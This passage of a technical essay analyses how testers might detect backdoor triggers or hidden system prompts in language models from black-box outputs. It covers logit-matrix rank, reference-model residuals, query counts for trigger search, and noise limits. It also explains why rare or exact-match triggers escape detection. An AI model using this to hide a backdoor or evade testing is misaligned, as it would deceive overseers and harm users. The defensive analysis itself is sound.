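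To measure how often this happens, they gave each model 100 different one-token system prompts and had it always choose the most likely next token. The user prompts came from a dataset of movie reviews. Even after 100 tokens of output, many system prompts had led to exactly the same text. The largest group with identical output contained about 35% of the system prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B.

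A better user prompt reveals much more. In a test with 1,000 system prompts on GPT-2, Liu and colleagues optimised a user prompt to make the outputs differ, which reduced the largest group to about 1%. But they used gradients from inside the model to find this prompt, and it consisted of numerical vectors instead of words, so an ordinary customer could neither find nor send it.

They also constructed hidden prompts that make the model produce the same text as a harmless prompt for a chosen number of tokens, and different text after that. A test with futures shorter than that number would detect no difference.

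These results depend on the tester seeing only text. Log-probabilities contain far more information. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows this by training a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from them. For Llama 2 Chat, a version using one generation step recovered 24% of prompts exactly, and a version using 64 steps recovered 51%. On a separate set of coding prompts, the method recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. The paper also reports strong results for hidden system messages.

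The method needs log-probabilities for a few thousand tokens at each step. Some services let users infer these by adjusting the scores of chosen tokens, but this takes many queries. At 32 steps, the method also recovered fewer prompts from the newer Llama 3 Instruct (33%) than from Llama 2 Chat (45%). Still, a constant system prompt can leave clear traces in the logits even though it adds nothing to the rank, so finding it requires examining the logits themselves.

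### Ordinary context also adds rank

A high rank isn't evidence of misbehaviour. If t in the first example were an instruction to answer in Spanish, and we measured the probability that the next word is Spanish, a rise from 0.01 to 0.9 would give exactly the same matrix as the backdoor.

Ray and colleagues list a document's language, a story's genre and who is speaking as early choices that affect everything after them. A persona that a chatbot adopts in its first message does the same. In Cagnetta and Christensen's model, each ordinary topic adds one to the rank, up to a limit set by the vocabulary. A tester who finds one more dimension than expected has found a dependence on context, but any of these could have caused it, not only a hidden trigger.

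Something outside the text may also raise the rank. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) suggest in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that OpenAI's probabilities vary between identical queries because slightly different copies of the model answer them. That would be a harmless hidden context. They also found that the singular values of nearly 6,000 next-token outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped off between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty outputs could account for the extra dimensions. If they were right, errors added about 500 dimensions, far more than a simple trigger would.

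The tester can reduce this problem by measuring something narrower, such as the probability that a piece of code is insecure. A change of language or persona then adds rank only if it affects security. But the tester must now know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and a rank test was appealing because it might not require that knowledge. Even a narrow measure can vary for innocent reasons, since a model may write less secure code for a difficult task than for an easy one.

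### Comparing the model with a trusted one

A natural reply is to look for state that a trusted model doesn't have. Suppose the tester sends the same $n$ histories and the same futures to a reference model and to the suspect, which gives the matrices $L_{\text{ref}}$ and $L_{\text{sus}}$. The strongest $r$ patterns across the histories in $L_{\text{ref}}$ span a subspace. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The part of the suspect's matrix outside this subspace is

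$$R = (I - UU^\top)\,L_{\text{sus}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|R\|^2}{\|L_{\text{sus}}\|^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The share $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. If one history's row is the sum of two others throughout the reference's subspace, the same relation holds in the part of the suspect's matrix that lies inside it. Any break in the relation must come from $R$.

For the one-token trigger, the clean reference has 0.01 in every cell, so its subspace contains only columns whose entries are all equal. Projecting a column onto this subspace replaces each entry with the column's average. The suspect's column (0.01, 0.9) averages 0.455, so its residual is (−0.445, 0.445). The table shows $\rho$ for the same four choices of histories and futures as before.

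| Histories | Futures | Rank of suspect | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, t | b, t | 2 | 16% |
| a, c | b, t | 1 | 0% |
| a, t | b, d | 1 | 49% |
| a, c | b, d | 1 | 0% |

The comparison detects the trigger whenever t is among the histories, even when the rank stays at 1. It still depends on coverage, because $\rho$ is zero when no history contains t. It would also miss a backdoor that is in the reference too, perhaps because both models come from the same poisoned base model, since that backdoor would be inside the subspace.

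Some harmless changes leave $\rho$ at zero too. If further training raised the rate of misbehaviour from 0.01 to 0.05 after every text, the suspect's columns would still have equal entries. If all the logits were multiplied by the same factor, the matrix would stay in the same subspace. The comparison is therefore better than subtracting one matrix from the other, which would flag both changes.

Most fine-tuning isn't so uniform, because it is usually meant to make a model respond differently to different situations. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests after the user mentions building a weapon. If t is that mention and the entries are probabilities of refusal, which training raised from 0.01 to 0.9, then $\rho$ is again 16%. The developer has added a state that the reference lacks, just as an attacker would.

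Because a large model's singular values shrink only gradually, $\rho$ isn't zero even when a model is compared with itself. With $r = 100$ and 10,000 singular values that follow OLMo-7B's power law exactly, $\rho$ would be 38%. A tester would therefore have to look for an increase over that baseline. Raising $r$ lowers the baseline, but once $r$ reaches the number of histories, the subspace can contain everything and $\rho$ is zero for any suspect model.

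No published experiment in this line of work has measured $\rho$ before and after ordinary fine-tuning, but related results suggest that the change could be large. Golowich and colleagues found that different trained models share much, but not all, of their column spaces. Finlayson and colleagues studied a different subspace, the set of next-token logits that a model's last layer can produce. They found that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, could be written as a weighted sum of outputs from that checkpoint but not from the others they tested. Ordinary training had therefore changed the subspace enough to distinguish a checkpoint from the one before it.

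That subspace would make a poor test for backdoors. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a change to the hidden prompt, or to any part of the model except the last layer, alters the logits but not the subspace. The test would therefore miss a backdoor made by changing only the earlier layers, and it would flag harmless further training of the whole model. The comparison has to include how the histories relate to one another, which $\rho$ measures.

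*Activation-matched Finetuning* reduces harmless differences by fine-tuning a clean public model on around 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations resemble the suspect's, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. A black-box tester could try matching logits instead. The matching prompts must not contain the trigger, or the clean model would learn the hidden behaviour too, but the test prompts must contain it or something close to it. A random split of the prompts could achieve this for a very rare trigger but not for a common one.

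Matching doesn't show what caused the remaining differences. On prompts about politically sensitive topics in China, the Chinese model Qwen2.5 scored 5.0 standard deviations above the norm on the same study's main measure, compared with 7.0 for the weakest planted backdoor. The study concludes that the difference in Qwen2.5 comes from training after the base model, but that the comparison can't show whether anyone intended it. According to the study, two independently trained assistants should also differ on sensitive prompts because they handle refusals differently, and it has no formal way to separate that from tampering.

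The residual is more useful as a guide to where to look. Each row of $R$ corresponds to one history, so the largest rows identify the texts after which the suspect model differs most from the reference. A person can read those texts, vary them and check what the model does next, but could not find them from the rank alone.

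## How many queries would detection take?

The residual can point to a triggered history only if the tester has already sent one. Detection therefore requires queries for two separate tasks, getting the trigger into the matrix and measuring the matrix accurately. Theorems about system identification mostly concern measurement, which often takes a manageable number of queries. Finding the trigger can take so many more that measurement hardly affects the total.

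### The cost of measurement

For a linear system, Oymak and Ozay (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, worked out how accurately an engineer can know the Hankel matrix after one run of finite length. The engineer sends random inputs of typical size $\sigma_u$, reads outputs with random errors of typical size $\sigma_z$, and estimates the first $T$ terms of the impulse response by least squares. With one input, one output and no disturbances inside the system, the error after about $N$ time steps is, with high probability, at most roughly

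$$\|\hat H - H\| \;\lesssim\; 8\,T\,\frac{\sigma_z}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{T+1}{N}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ now means the largest singular value. The bound holds if $T$ is long enough for the response to have faded and $N$ is somewhat larger than $T$.

An error can shift each singular value by at most the size of the error. To distinguish a true singular value $\sigma$ from zero, the engineer therefore needs an error below about $\sigma/2$. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so the number of readings needed grows as $1/\sigma^2$. In the earlier example with two processes, the second singular value was 0.033 when the slow process had strength 0.1 and about 0.0004 when it had strength 0.001. By this rule, detecting the slow process at the lower strength takes about 7,000 times as many readings.

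Tsiamis and Pappas (2019), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Stochastic System Identification*, proved nearly the same rate for a system that the engineer can only watch, with random disturbances as its only input. Larger disturbances move the state more, which reveals more of it, but they also make each output harder to predict.

The result also covers memory that never fades, which a latched trigger creates. According to *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (2020), some earlier bounds applied only to fading memory and worsened as the fading slowed, a problem closely tied to learning from one long run. Someone testing a language model can avoid this problem by starting a new text at any time.

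A similar condition applies to hidden Markov models. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) proved that a method using only a singular value decomposition and matrix multiplications learns such a model efficiently if the smallest singular value of its parameters is not too close to zero. The number of samples it needs doesn't depend directly on the size of the vocabulary, which is useful for language.

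### When a small system is hard to learn

The smallest singular value can shrink exponentially as the number of states grows. For example, in a chain of processes, the input might drive only the first, and each might pass a tenth of its value to the next. Each process would then be ten times fainter than the one before, so detecting it would take 100 times as many readings. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) proves that some classes of linear systems require a number of samples exponential in the number of states, whatever the algorithm.

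This difficulty can be removed by applying random disturbances directly to every process in the chain, since the last process would then no longer depend on a faint signal from the first. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes systems that are easy to identify because noise excites all their modes, although learning to stabilise them can still take exponentially many samples.

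Noisy parity, which Golowich and colleagues fitted into two dimensions, is hard for a different reason. Suppose each text has 100 random bits and a final bit that correctly shows, 90% of the time, whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A few hundred of the model's texts contain enough information to identify the subset. But a guess that is wrong about even one position predicts the final bit no better than chance, so an observer can't tell when a guess is close. There are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the right one.

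A tester who can choose the bits needs only 101 queries. They send 100 zeros and read the probability that the next bit is 1, then repeat this with each bit changed to 1 on its own. The probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 exactly when the changed bit belongs to the subset.

### Learning a model by choosing the queries

Mahajan and colleagues (2023) and Liu and Moitra (2025) used this kind of access to learn hidden Markov models and other models whose text probabilities form a low-rank matrix. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* points out that the matrix for a large language model is not close to low-rank. Two randomly chosen histories almost never lead to the same long continuation, so their rows of probabilities barely overlap, and a row can't be a weighted sum of the others.

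The paper's own algorithm works with logits. Slightly simplified, it has five steps:

1. Start with one future for each position in the text.
2. Let the model write many texts and use their beginnings as histories. Query each history with the current futures, both directly and with every possible token inserted at the cut. Choose a set of basis histories whose weighted sums reproduce the other rows, with no weight larger than 2.
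3. Let the model write some new texts. At each position, find weights that express the text so far in terms of the basis histories.
4. Check whether these weights also work for the way each new text continued. If they get a logit wrong by more than a set threshold, add that continuation to the futures and return to step 2.
5. Stop when a whole batch of new texts passes.

Step 3 solves for the weights at all positions together, using linear programming. If it worked forward one token at a time, the weights could grow exponentially with the length of the text.

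The algorithm adds futures as it goes because a fixed sample can miss differences that matter later. Suppose one history gives two tokens the logits (20, 0) and another gives them (20, 10). Both histories almost always produce the first token, so ordinary samples look identical. But if a weighted sum multiplies each row by 1/20, the logits become (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the first token's probability is 73% for the first history and 62% for the second.

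The rank limits how many futures the algorithm has to add. In a model of logit rank $d$, each future $f$ corresponds to a vector $\psi(f)$ of $d$ numbers. A proposed relation between histories has an error vector $e$, also of $d$ numbers, and its error on a particular future is the inner product $\langle e, \psi(f)\rangle$. If the relation holds for every future on the list but fails for a new one, $e$ is perpendicular to all the old vectors but not to the new one, so the new vector can't be a weighted sum of the old ones. This can happen at most $d$ times at each position, because a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ independent vectors. When the readings contain small errors, the elliptical potential lemma gives a similar limit, about $d$ times a logarithmic factor.

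A backdoor that adds six dimensions would therefore cause only a few extra surprises at each position, but they are hard for the algorithm to find.

### What the theorem guarantees in practice

For texts of length $T$ from a vocabulary of $|\Sigma|$ tokens, the paper bounds the number of queries for a model of exact logit rank $d$ by roughly

$$\frac{T^{13}\,d^4\,|\Sigma|}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the allowed *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the copy and the original assign to any set of texts. With $T = 100$, $d = 1{,}000$, $|\Sigma| = 100{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $10^{47}$ queries. That is far fewer than the $10^{500}$ possible texts of that length, but still too many for anyone to send. It is only an upper limit, and the simplified version that copied TinyStories-8M must have used far fewer. Measuring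 one matrix also takes far fewer queries than learning a whole model. The matrix of 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures that Golowich and colleagues built takes 100 million.

Real models also don't meet the theorem's conditions. When the logit rank is only approximately $d$, the theorem requires the average error in the logits to be below about $d^{-9.5}$, but the error measured in OLMo2-1b falls only as about $d^{-0.1}$. Doubling the rank would have to reduce the error by a factor of about 700, but it reduces it by only about 7%. The full condition also depends on $T$ and $|\Sigma|$. With the values above, the average error would have to be below about $10^{-110}$ for the guarantee to be meaningful, which is far smaller than a computer's rounding errors. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on $d$. For now, the theorem explains why choosing queries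 helps but gives no realistic estimate of how many queries a test would need.

These counts assume that every query returns a full set of logits. A tester who sees only sampled tokens has to estimate the logits from them. The paper shows that about $e^{2\lambda}|\Sigma|/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate all the centred logits to within $\varepsilon$ if none exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value. With $\lambda = 10$, the same vocabulary and an error of 0.1, this is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ samples for one history and one future.

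Some services let the user raise the *temperature*, a number that divides all the logits before sampling. At a temperature of 10, the logits in this example would lie between −1 and 1, and the total would fall to about 7 billion, even though the tester must now estimate each logit ten times more precisely. Tracking one common token takes far fewer samples. If its probability is 0.3, about 230 samples give its log-probability with a standard error of 0.1.

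### Why efficient learning can miss a backdoor

An algorithm that can learn any model of low logit rank may still miss a backdoor that adds only a few dimensions, because its guarantee is in terms of total variation distance, which weights each text by how often the model writes it.

Suppose a clean model and a backdoored one behave identically until the trigger appears, and the trigger appears in a text with probability $p$. If both models write a text using the same random draws, the two texts are identical unless the trigger appears, so the total variation distance between the models is at most $p$. If $p$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the algorithm can return a perfect copy of the clean model and still satisfy its guarantee. Setting $\varepsilon$ below $p$ would rule this out, but the bound on the number of queries grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

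The choice of queries is also unhelpful for finding triggers. Every query consists of pieces of two texts that the model wrote, with an arbitrary token after each piece. The queries therefore stay close to ordinary text, where measurements suggest that the low-rank approximation works. Liu and Moitra's earlier algorithm could query texts the model almost never writes, so a guarantee based on average behaviour would not have been enough for it. Staying close to ordinary text helps produce a faithful copy, but it makes the algorithm less likely to try strange phrases.

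Logit rank alone is a poor guide to how hard a secret is to find. The noisy parity model has a logit rank of at most two, and so does a second model that hides a password. The second model also outputs 100 random bits and then a final bit, but its final bit is usually 1 if the first 100 bits match the password and usually 0 otherwise.

| Secret | From the model's own texts | With chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
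| Subset used for parity | No efficient method known | 101 queries |
| Password | About $10^{30}$ texts | Up to about $10^{30}$ queries |

Choosing the inputs solves the parity problem because flipping any bit in the subset changes the answer, whatever the other bits are. In the password model, flipping a bit has no effect unless the other 99 are correct. A wrong guess rules out one password and gives no information about which of the others is right.

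### Searching for three tokens

A trigger phrase can work like a password. Suppose a backdoor needs three particular tokens in a row, and a near miss doesn't change the output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible phrases.

No choice of queries avoids this search. Suppose we run a test on the clean model and list every three-token phrase in its queries. A backdoored model whose trigger is not on the list gives the same answers, so the test sends the same queries and reaches the same verdict. A test that never flags the clean model and catches a randomly chosen trigger at least half the time must therefore try at least half of the $10^{15}$ phrases. This applies to spectral tests and to tests that use earlier answers to choose each query. Agarwal and colleagues state more generally that, in the worst case, a black-box check that must never miss a violation needs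 a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs.

At 1,000 queries per second, trying one phrase at a time would take about 32,000 years. If the trigger is latched and works anywhere in the text, the tester can pack many phrases into one query. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 three-token phrases, so about $10^{12}$ texts could cover every possible three-token phrase, which would take about 32 years at the same rate. Once one of these texts changed the model's behaviour, the tester could find the trigger in about ten more queries by repeatedly halving the text.

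Joining every history to every future helps only a little. With 10,000 random histories and 10,000 random futures, the joined texts contain about 200 million different phrases that span the cut. If each history and future is 50 tokens long, phrases within a single history or future add only about a million more. The matrix therefore has about a one-in-five-million chance of containing a particular trigger.

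### Triggers that are easier to reach

The next table shows how the search grows with the number of candidates. The last column assumes a latched trigger and texts of 1,000 tokens.

| Trigger | One candidate per query | Many candidates per query |
|---|---|---|
| Any one token | 100,000 | 100 |
| Three words from a list of 3,000 common ones | 27 billion | 27 million |
| Any three tokens | $10^{15}$ | $10^{12}$ |

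A tester can easily try every one-token trigger, because step 2 of the learning algorithm already inserts every token in the vocabulary at the cut. A well-funded tester could also find a trigger made of three common words if the trigger latches, assuming each word is a single token.

Partial matches make a much bigger difference. If each correct token shifts the logits measurably, the tester can find a three-token trigger one token at a time, in at most 300,000 queries instead of $10^{15}$. Some real backdoors also don't need the exact trigger. The Llama-3.1 sleeper agents, for example, often fired on three of the trigger's five tokens. If any three tokens in their correct places were enough, a random five-token string would set off the backdoor with a probability of about $10^{-14}$, compared with $10^{-25}$ if all five were required. That is still too unlikely to find by guessing, but the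 probability depends heavily on how training generalised the trigger.

Some triggers have few possible values. A tester can check the next 50 years with 50 queries, one per year, and can check for a trigger on any of the first 20 turns with one 20-turn conversation. The tester has to suspect that the date or turn number matters, but doesn't have to guess which value sets off the trigger or what the model will then do.

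A trigger topic is easier to hit by random sampling than a fixed string because many different sentences can mention it. If a fraction $p$ of passages would set off the backdoor, a random sample of about $3/p$ passages has a 95% chance of including at least one. For a topic that appears in one passage in a million, the sample would need about three million passages.

The fraction $p$ also depends on where the passages come from. A model may rarely write about a subject that its users often raise, so real user messages could contain triggers that the model's own text would not. A sample of user messages is best for finding triggers that ordinary users would set off by accident, and is almost useless for finding a secret phrase that only the attacker will type.

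### Detecting a hidden context

A tester doesn't have to search for a hidden context if it changes by itself between sessions. The number of queries needed then depends on how often the context changes and how much it affects the replies.

In the earlier example with two system prompts, both replies were bad in about 8% of sessions, compared with 1% if they had been independent, so 100 sessions would be enough to see the difference.

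Smaller effects take many more sessions to detect. Suppose the two rates were 19% and 27.2%, the figures CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1's code without trigger words and with the Tibet setting. If the service used the second prompt in a tenth of its sessions, the determinant of the table would be only 0.0006. After $N$ sessions, random variation in the measured determinant is about $0.159/\sqrt N$, so a result three standard errors from zero would take about 620,000 sessions. A tester who could set the system prompt would need only about 470 replies under each prompt. The gap is so large because the number of sessions grows as the inverse fourth power of the difference between the rates, while the number of replies needed for a direct comparison grows only as the inverse square.

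Longer sessions considerably reduce the number of queries needed. Twenty replies form 190 pairs, so about 3,300 sessions of that length give roughly the same evidence as 620,000 sessions with two replies each. This assumes that the replies depend on each other only through the hidden context.

With many hidden contexts, a spectral method may also use the data less efficiently than other methods. In the topic model that Cagnetta and Christensen studied, with $D$ equally common topics and a larger vocabulary of $K$ words, most of the eigenvalues that identify the topics are about $1/(DK)$. The sampling error in the matrix is about $1/\sqrt{KN}$ after $N$ independent pairs of words, so it falls below these eigenvalues only when $N$ exceeds about $D^2K$. For 100 contexts and 1,000 possible outcomes, this requires about 10 million pairs.

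An ideal learner that uses whole documents needs about $DK$ words in total, or 100,000 in this case, and the small transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained improved at the same rate. Their spectral estimate rests partly on a heuristic comparison of signal and noise, and they derived it under different assumptions. The comparison therefore reliably shows only that the spectral estimate grows with the square of $D$, while the ideal learner's grows in proportion to $D$.

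These figures are for recovering every topic. Testing only whether there is more than one context takes much less data. Even so, training a small model on the recorded sessions may take fewer resources than computing singular values. If the small model predicts a reply better when given an earlier reply from the same session, and that earlier reply was never part of the service's model's input, the two replies probably share a hidden cause.

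## How much noise can the test bear?

A tester who has included a triggered history in the matrix still has to detect its effect in noisy measurements. Sampling, rounding and changes inside the service all add errors to the entries. Even tiny errors hide the exact rank, because a square matrix has less than full rank only if its determinant is zero, and independent random errors almost never leave it at exactly zero. The tester therefore has to determine which singular values are too large for noise to explain.

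### The singular values of noise

Write the measured matrix as $M + E$, where $M$ holds the true values and $E$ the errors. *Weyl's inequality*, which *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) lists among the basic tools of the field, limits how far the errors can move any singular value:

$$|\sigma_i(M+E) - \sigma_i(M)| \le \|E\|.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value and $\|E\|$ is the largest singular value of the error matrix $E$. The inequality holds for any errors, so the remaining question is how large $\|E\|$ can be.

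Suppose the matrix has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and each entry has an independent, normally distributed error of typical size $s$. According to a theorem in Rudelson and Vershynin's *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010), the largest singular value of the errors is on average no more than

$$s(\sqrt n + \sqrt m),$$

which I will call the *noise edge*. The chance of exceeding it by $5s$ is below one in 100,000. With $n = m = 1{,}000$ and $s = 0.1$, the edge is 6.3.

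The same theorem gives a lower limit. If the matrix had 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns and the true values were all zero, noise alone would produce singular values from about 3.2 to about 9.5, and counting the nonzero ones would give 1,000 dimensions instead of zero.

### One triggered row among random errors

The latched trigger from the earlier example raises the probability of misbehaviour from 0.01 to 0.9. If one of 1,000 histories contains the trigger, there are 1,000 futures, and the tester subtracts the clean rate of 0.01 from every entry, the matrix without errors would have one row of 0.89s and zeros everywhere else. Its only non-zero singular value would be $0.89 \times \sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 28, compared with a noise edge of 6.3. By Weyl's inequality, errors could not lower it below about 22.

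If a model misbehaves 1% of the time, one sampled reply per entry would be enough to achieve an error of about 0.1, because a single reply scored 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.1$.

For weaker triggers, Weyl's inequality is too cautious, because it allows for errors that line up against the signal. It guarantees that a signal will stand out only if the true singular value is more than twice the noise edge, or 12.6 in this case. Independent errors don't line up like that. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that in large matrices a signal rises above the edge once its true singular value exceeds

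$$s(nm)^{1/4}.$$

To show above the noise edge, a signal must exceed the *spiked-matrix threshold*, which is 3.2 in the example, half the edge. A signal weaker than the edge can still show above it because the noise inflates the measured value. In a square matrix, a true singular value $\sigma$ above the threshold appears at about $\sigma + s^2n/\sigma$, so a true value of 5 would be measured as about 7. Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge, as if there were no signal.

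*The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) illustrates this with a 100-by-100 matrix whose noise edge is 2. The matrix contains two planted signals with singular values of 1.7 and 2.5, which should appear at about 2.3 and 2.9. Both are visible, although the 1.7 signal started below the edge.

The measured singular vector gives each history's share in a pattern, so it can be used to identify the triggered rows. For a square matrix, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formula gives the squared overlap between this vector and the true pattern as $1 - 1/\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the true singular value divided by the threshold. The squared overlap is zero at the threshold, 75% at twice the threshold and about 99% for the trigger with a singular value of 28.

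### Weak effects in many rows

A weak effect is easier to find if several histories set it off. If $k$ rows shift by the same amount $\delta$ in every column, the singular value is $\delta\sqrt{km}$. For a square matrix, this exceeds the spiked-matrix threshold when

$$\delta > \frac{s}{\sqrt k}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, a single row must shift by more than 0.1, but 100 rows need to shift by only 0.01 each. The shift can go up in some columns and down in others, as long as the triggered rows share the same pattern.

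A more realistic effect is the one CrowdStrike reported, where the rate of insecure code rose from 19% without trigger words to 27.2% with the Tibet setting. A single reply with a 19% chance of being insecure has a standard deviation of 0.39. With 1,000 histories, 1,000 coding tasks and one reply per entry, the shift of 0.082 passes the threshold when about 23 of the histories contain the trigger. The tester would want more triggered histories than that, because a signal right at the threshold is indistinguishable from noise.

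### A trigger among ordinary language

The calculations so far assume that the tester has subtracted the model's normal behavior. A real logit matrix also contains the variation of ordinary language, which does not resemble random error. Golowich and colleagues point out that the singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers are all roughly the same size. Those of a logit matrix start very large and shrink slowly, so a trigger can be far above the noise edge and still be hard to notice.

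An illustrative calculation shows how deeply ordinary patterns can bury it. Suppose the logits have a root-mean-square size of 2 and the singular values follow the power law measured for OLMo-7B, $i^{-0.536}$, exactly. With 1,000 histories and $m$ columns, the sum of the squared entries is $4 \times 1{,}000 \times m$, which fixes the scale:

$$\sigma_i \approx 25.8\,\sqrt m\; i^{-0.536}.$$

If a trigger shifts every logit in one row by $\Delta$, either up or down, in a pattern unlike the ordinary ones, it adds a singular value of about $\Delta\sqrt m$. The table shows where that value would fall in the list.

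| Histories | Triggered histories | Position for a shift of 5 logits | Position for a shift of 1 logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | about 20th | about 430th |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1st | about 6th |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 150th | about 3,100th |

A shift of 5 logits multiplies a token's odds by about 150, but the value it produces ranks only 20th in the spectrum. The neighbouring values differ from it by 2 or 3%, so it does not stand out. Adding clean histories makes the trigger harder to detect, because they strengthen the ordinary patterns but not the trigger.

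Repeating queries doesn't help either. With 1,000 columns and $s = 0.1$, the noise edge is again 6.3, while even the weakest ordinary pattern would have a singular value of about 20, though real singular values drop faster near the end of the list. Random error is already too small to matter, and reducing it further would only give more accurate measurements of the ordinary patterns.

Removing ordinary behaviour helps. If subtracting a trusted model's logits reduced the root-mean-square size from 2 to 0.2, and the remainder followed the same power law, the row shifted by 1 logit would move from about 430th to about 6th. Whether the trusted model can remove that much depends on how closely it matches the suspect model.

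### Errors in estimated probabilities

The noise edge also assumes that every entry has an error of the same size, which is untrue when the tester estimates log-probabilities by sampling. For a token with probability $p$, the standard error after $N$ samples is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

With 1,000 samples, the standard error of the estimated log-probability is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.3 and 0.31 for one with a probability of 0.01. At a probability of 0.001, the error is about 1, and in more than a third of cases the token never appears, so its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is undefined.

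Rare tokens can therefore produce false signals. If one column of the 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has independent errors of size 1, that column alone creates a singular value of about 32, more than the strong trigger's 28. The tester can keep the noisiest columns from dominating by dividing each column by its typical error before computing the singular values. This scaling doesn't change the rank of the true matrix.

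### Interfaces that show only the top tokens

Log-probabilities from the service avoid sampling error, but they cover only the top five to 20 tokens. When a token is missing from one answer's list but present in others, Chauvin and colleagues give it the lowest log-probability on that list, because its true value can't be higher.

Replacing hidden values with the cutoff is sensible for comparing averages, but it can increase the matrix's rank. In the matrix on the left below, each entry is the sum of a number from the history and a number from the future, so the rank is 2. On the right, the interface hides values below −1, and the tester has filled the gap with −1.

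$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The singular values are 2.45, 2.45 and 0 for the matrix on the left and 2.46, 1.70 and 0.24 for the one on the right, so one filled entry has raised the rank from 2 to 3. Repeating the query gives the same wrong value, so averaging can't remove the error.

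A tester could keep only the tokens that appear in every list, but a trigger may work by pushing ordinary tokens off the list and new ones onto it, and this filter would discard those tokens. Golowich and colleagues avoided the problem because they had full logits, so they could read the same 50 tokens for a given future after every history, however unlikely the history had made them. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test with the same limit, which tracks the balance between compliance words and refusal words as a model writes. That test needs full logits or the log-probabilities of those particular words, so the usual list of top tokens is not enough.

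With a short list, the tester also cannot centre the logits, because the average over the whole vocabulary is unknown. If one fixed token is always on the list, the tester can subtract its log-probability instead, which preserves the low rank. Any error in that token's value then affects the values of all the other tokens in the same answer.

### Servers that answer differently

A service can return different log-probabilities for the same prompt even when the model hasn't changed. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this can happen even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues trace the variation to this rounding combined with batching. A server that batches processes several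 users' requests together, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source. A provider could turn off this kind of batching, but Gond and colleagues note that the server would then handle far fewer requests.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Reproducibility* by running four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor. They ran each question 50 times, in batches with other questions. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across models and processors.

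Most of the small variations in probability were in tokens with probabilities near 0. The logits varied by similar amounts regardless of probability. A small change in a token's logit changes its probability by about $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the same disturbance moves a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as far as one of 0.99. The noise formulas assume equal errors, which is closer to true for a matrix of logits than for a matrix of probabilities.

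These errors are small enough for the test. A range of 5 percentage points around a probability of 0.5 is a range of 0.2 in the logit. If the errors were normally distributed, 50 readings would span about 4.5 standard deviations, so the typical error would be about 0.04, less than half the 0.1 used above. But Fu and colleagues used a single processor at a time, and they expect more variation when a model is spread over several.

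Errors shared by many rows are more dangerous than large independent ones. Suppose a service uses two machines whose logits differ by 0.05 in every column, and the tester measures half the histories on each. After subtracting the overall average, every entry in the 1,000-by-1,000 matrix is 0.025 too high or too low. This produces a singular value of 25, almost as large as the strong trigger's 28. Sending the queries in random order makes the same errors act like independent noise, with an edge of only 1.6.

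The model itself might also change during a slow test. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long test has about a 7% chance of including one.

### Choosing the rank

The tester needs a rule for separating the singular values that carry signal from those that are noise. The simplest is to plot them and look for a gap or a bend. Gavish and Donoho explain that when a matrix consists of a few strong patterns plus independent noise, the bend lies where the noise begins. A language model's singular values follow a smooth power law, so their plot has no such bend.

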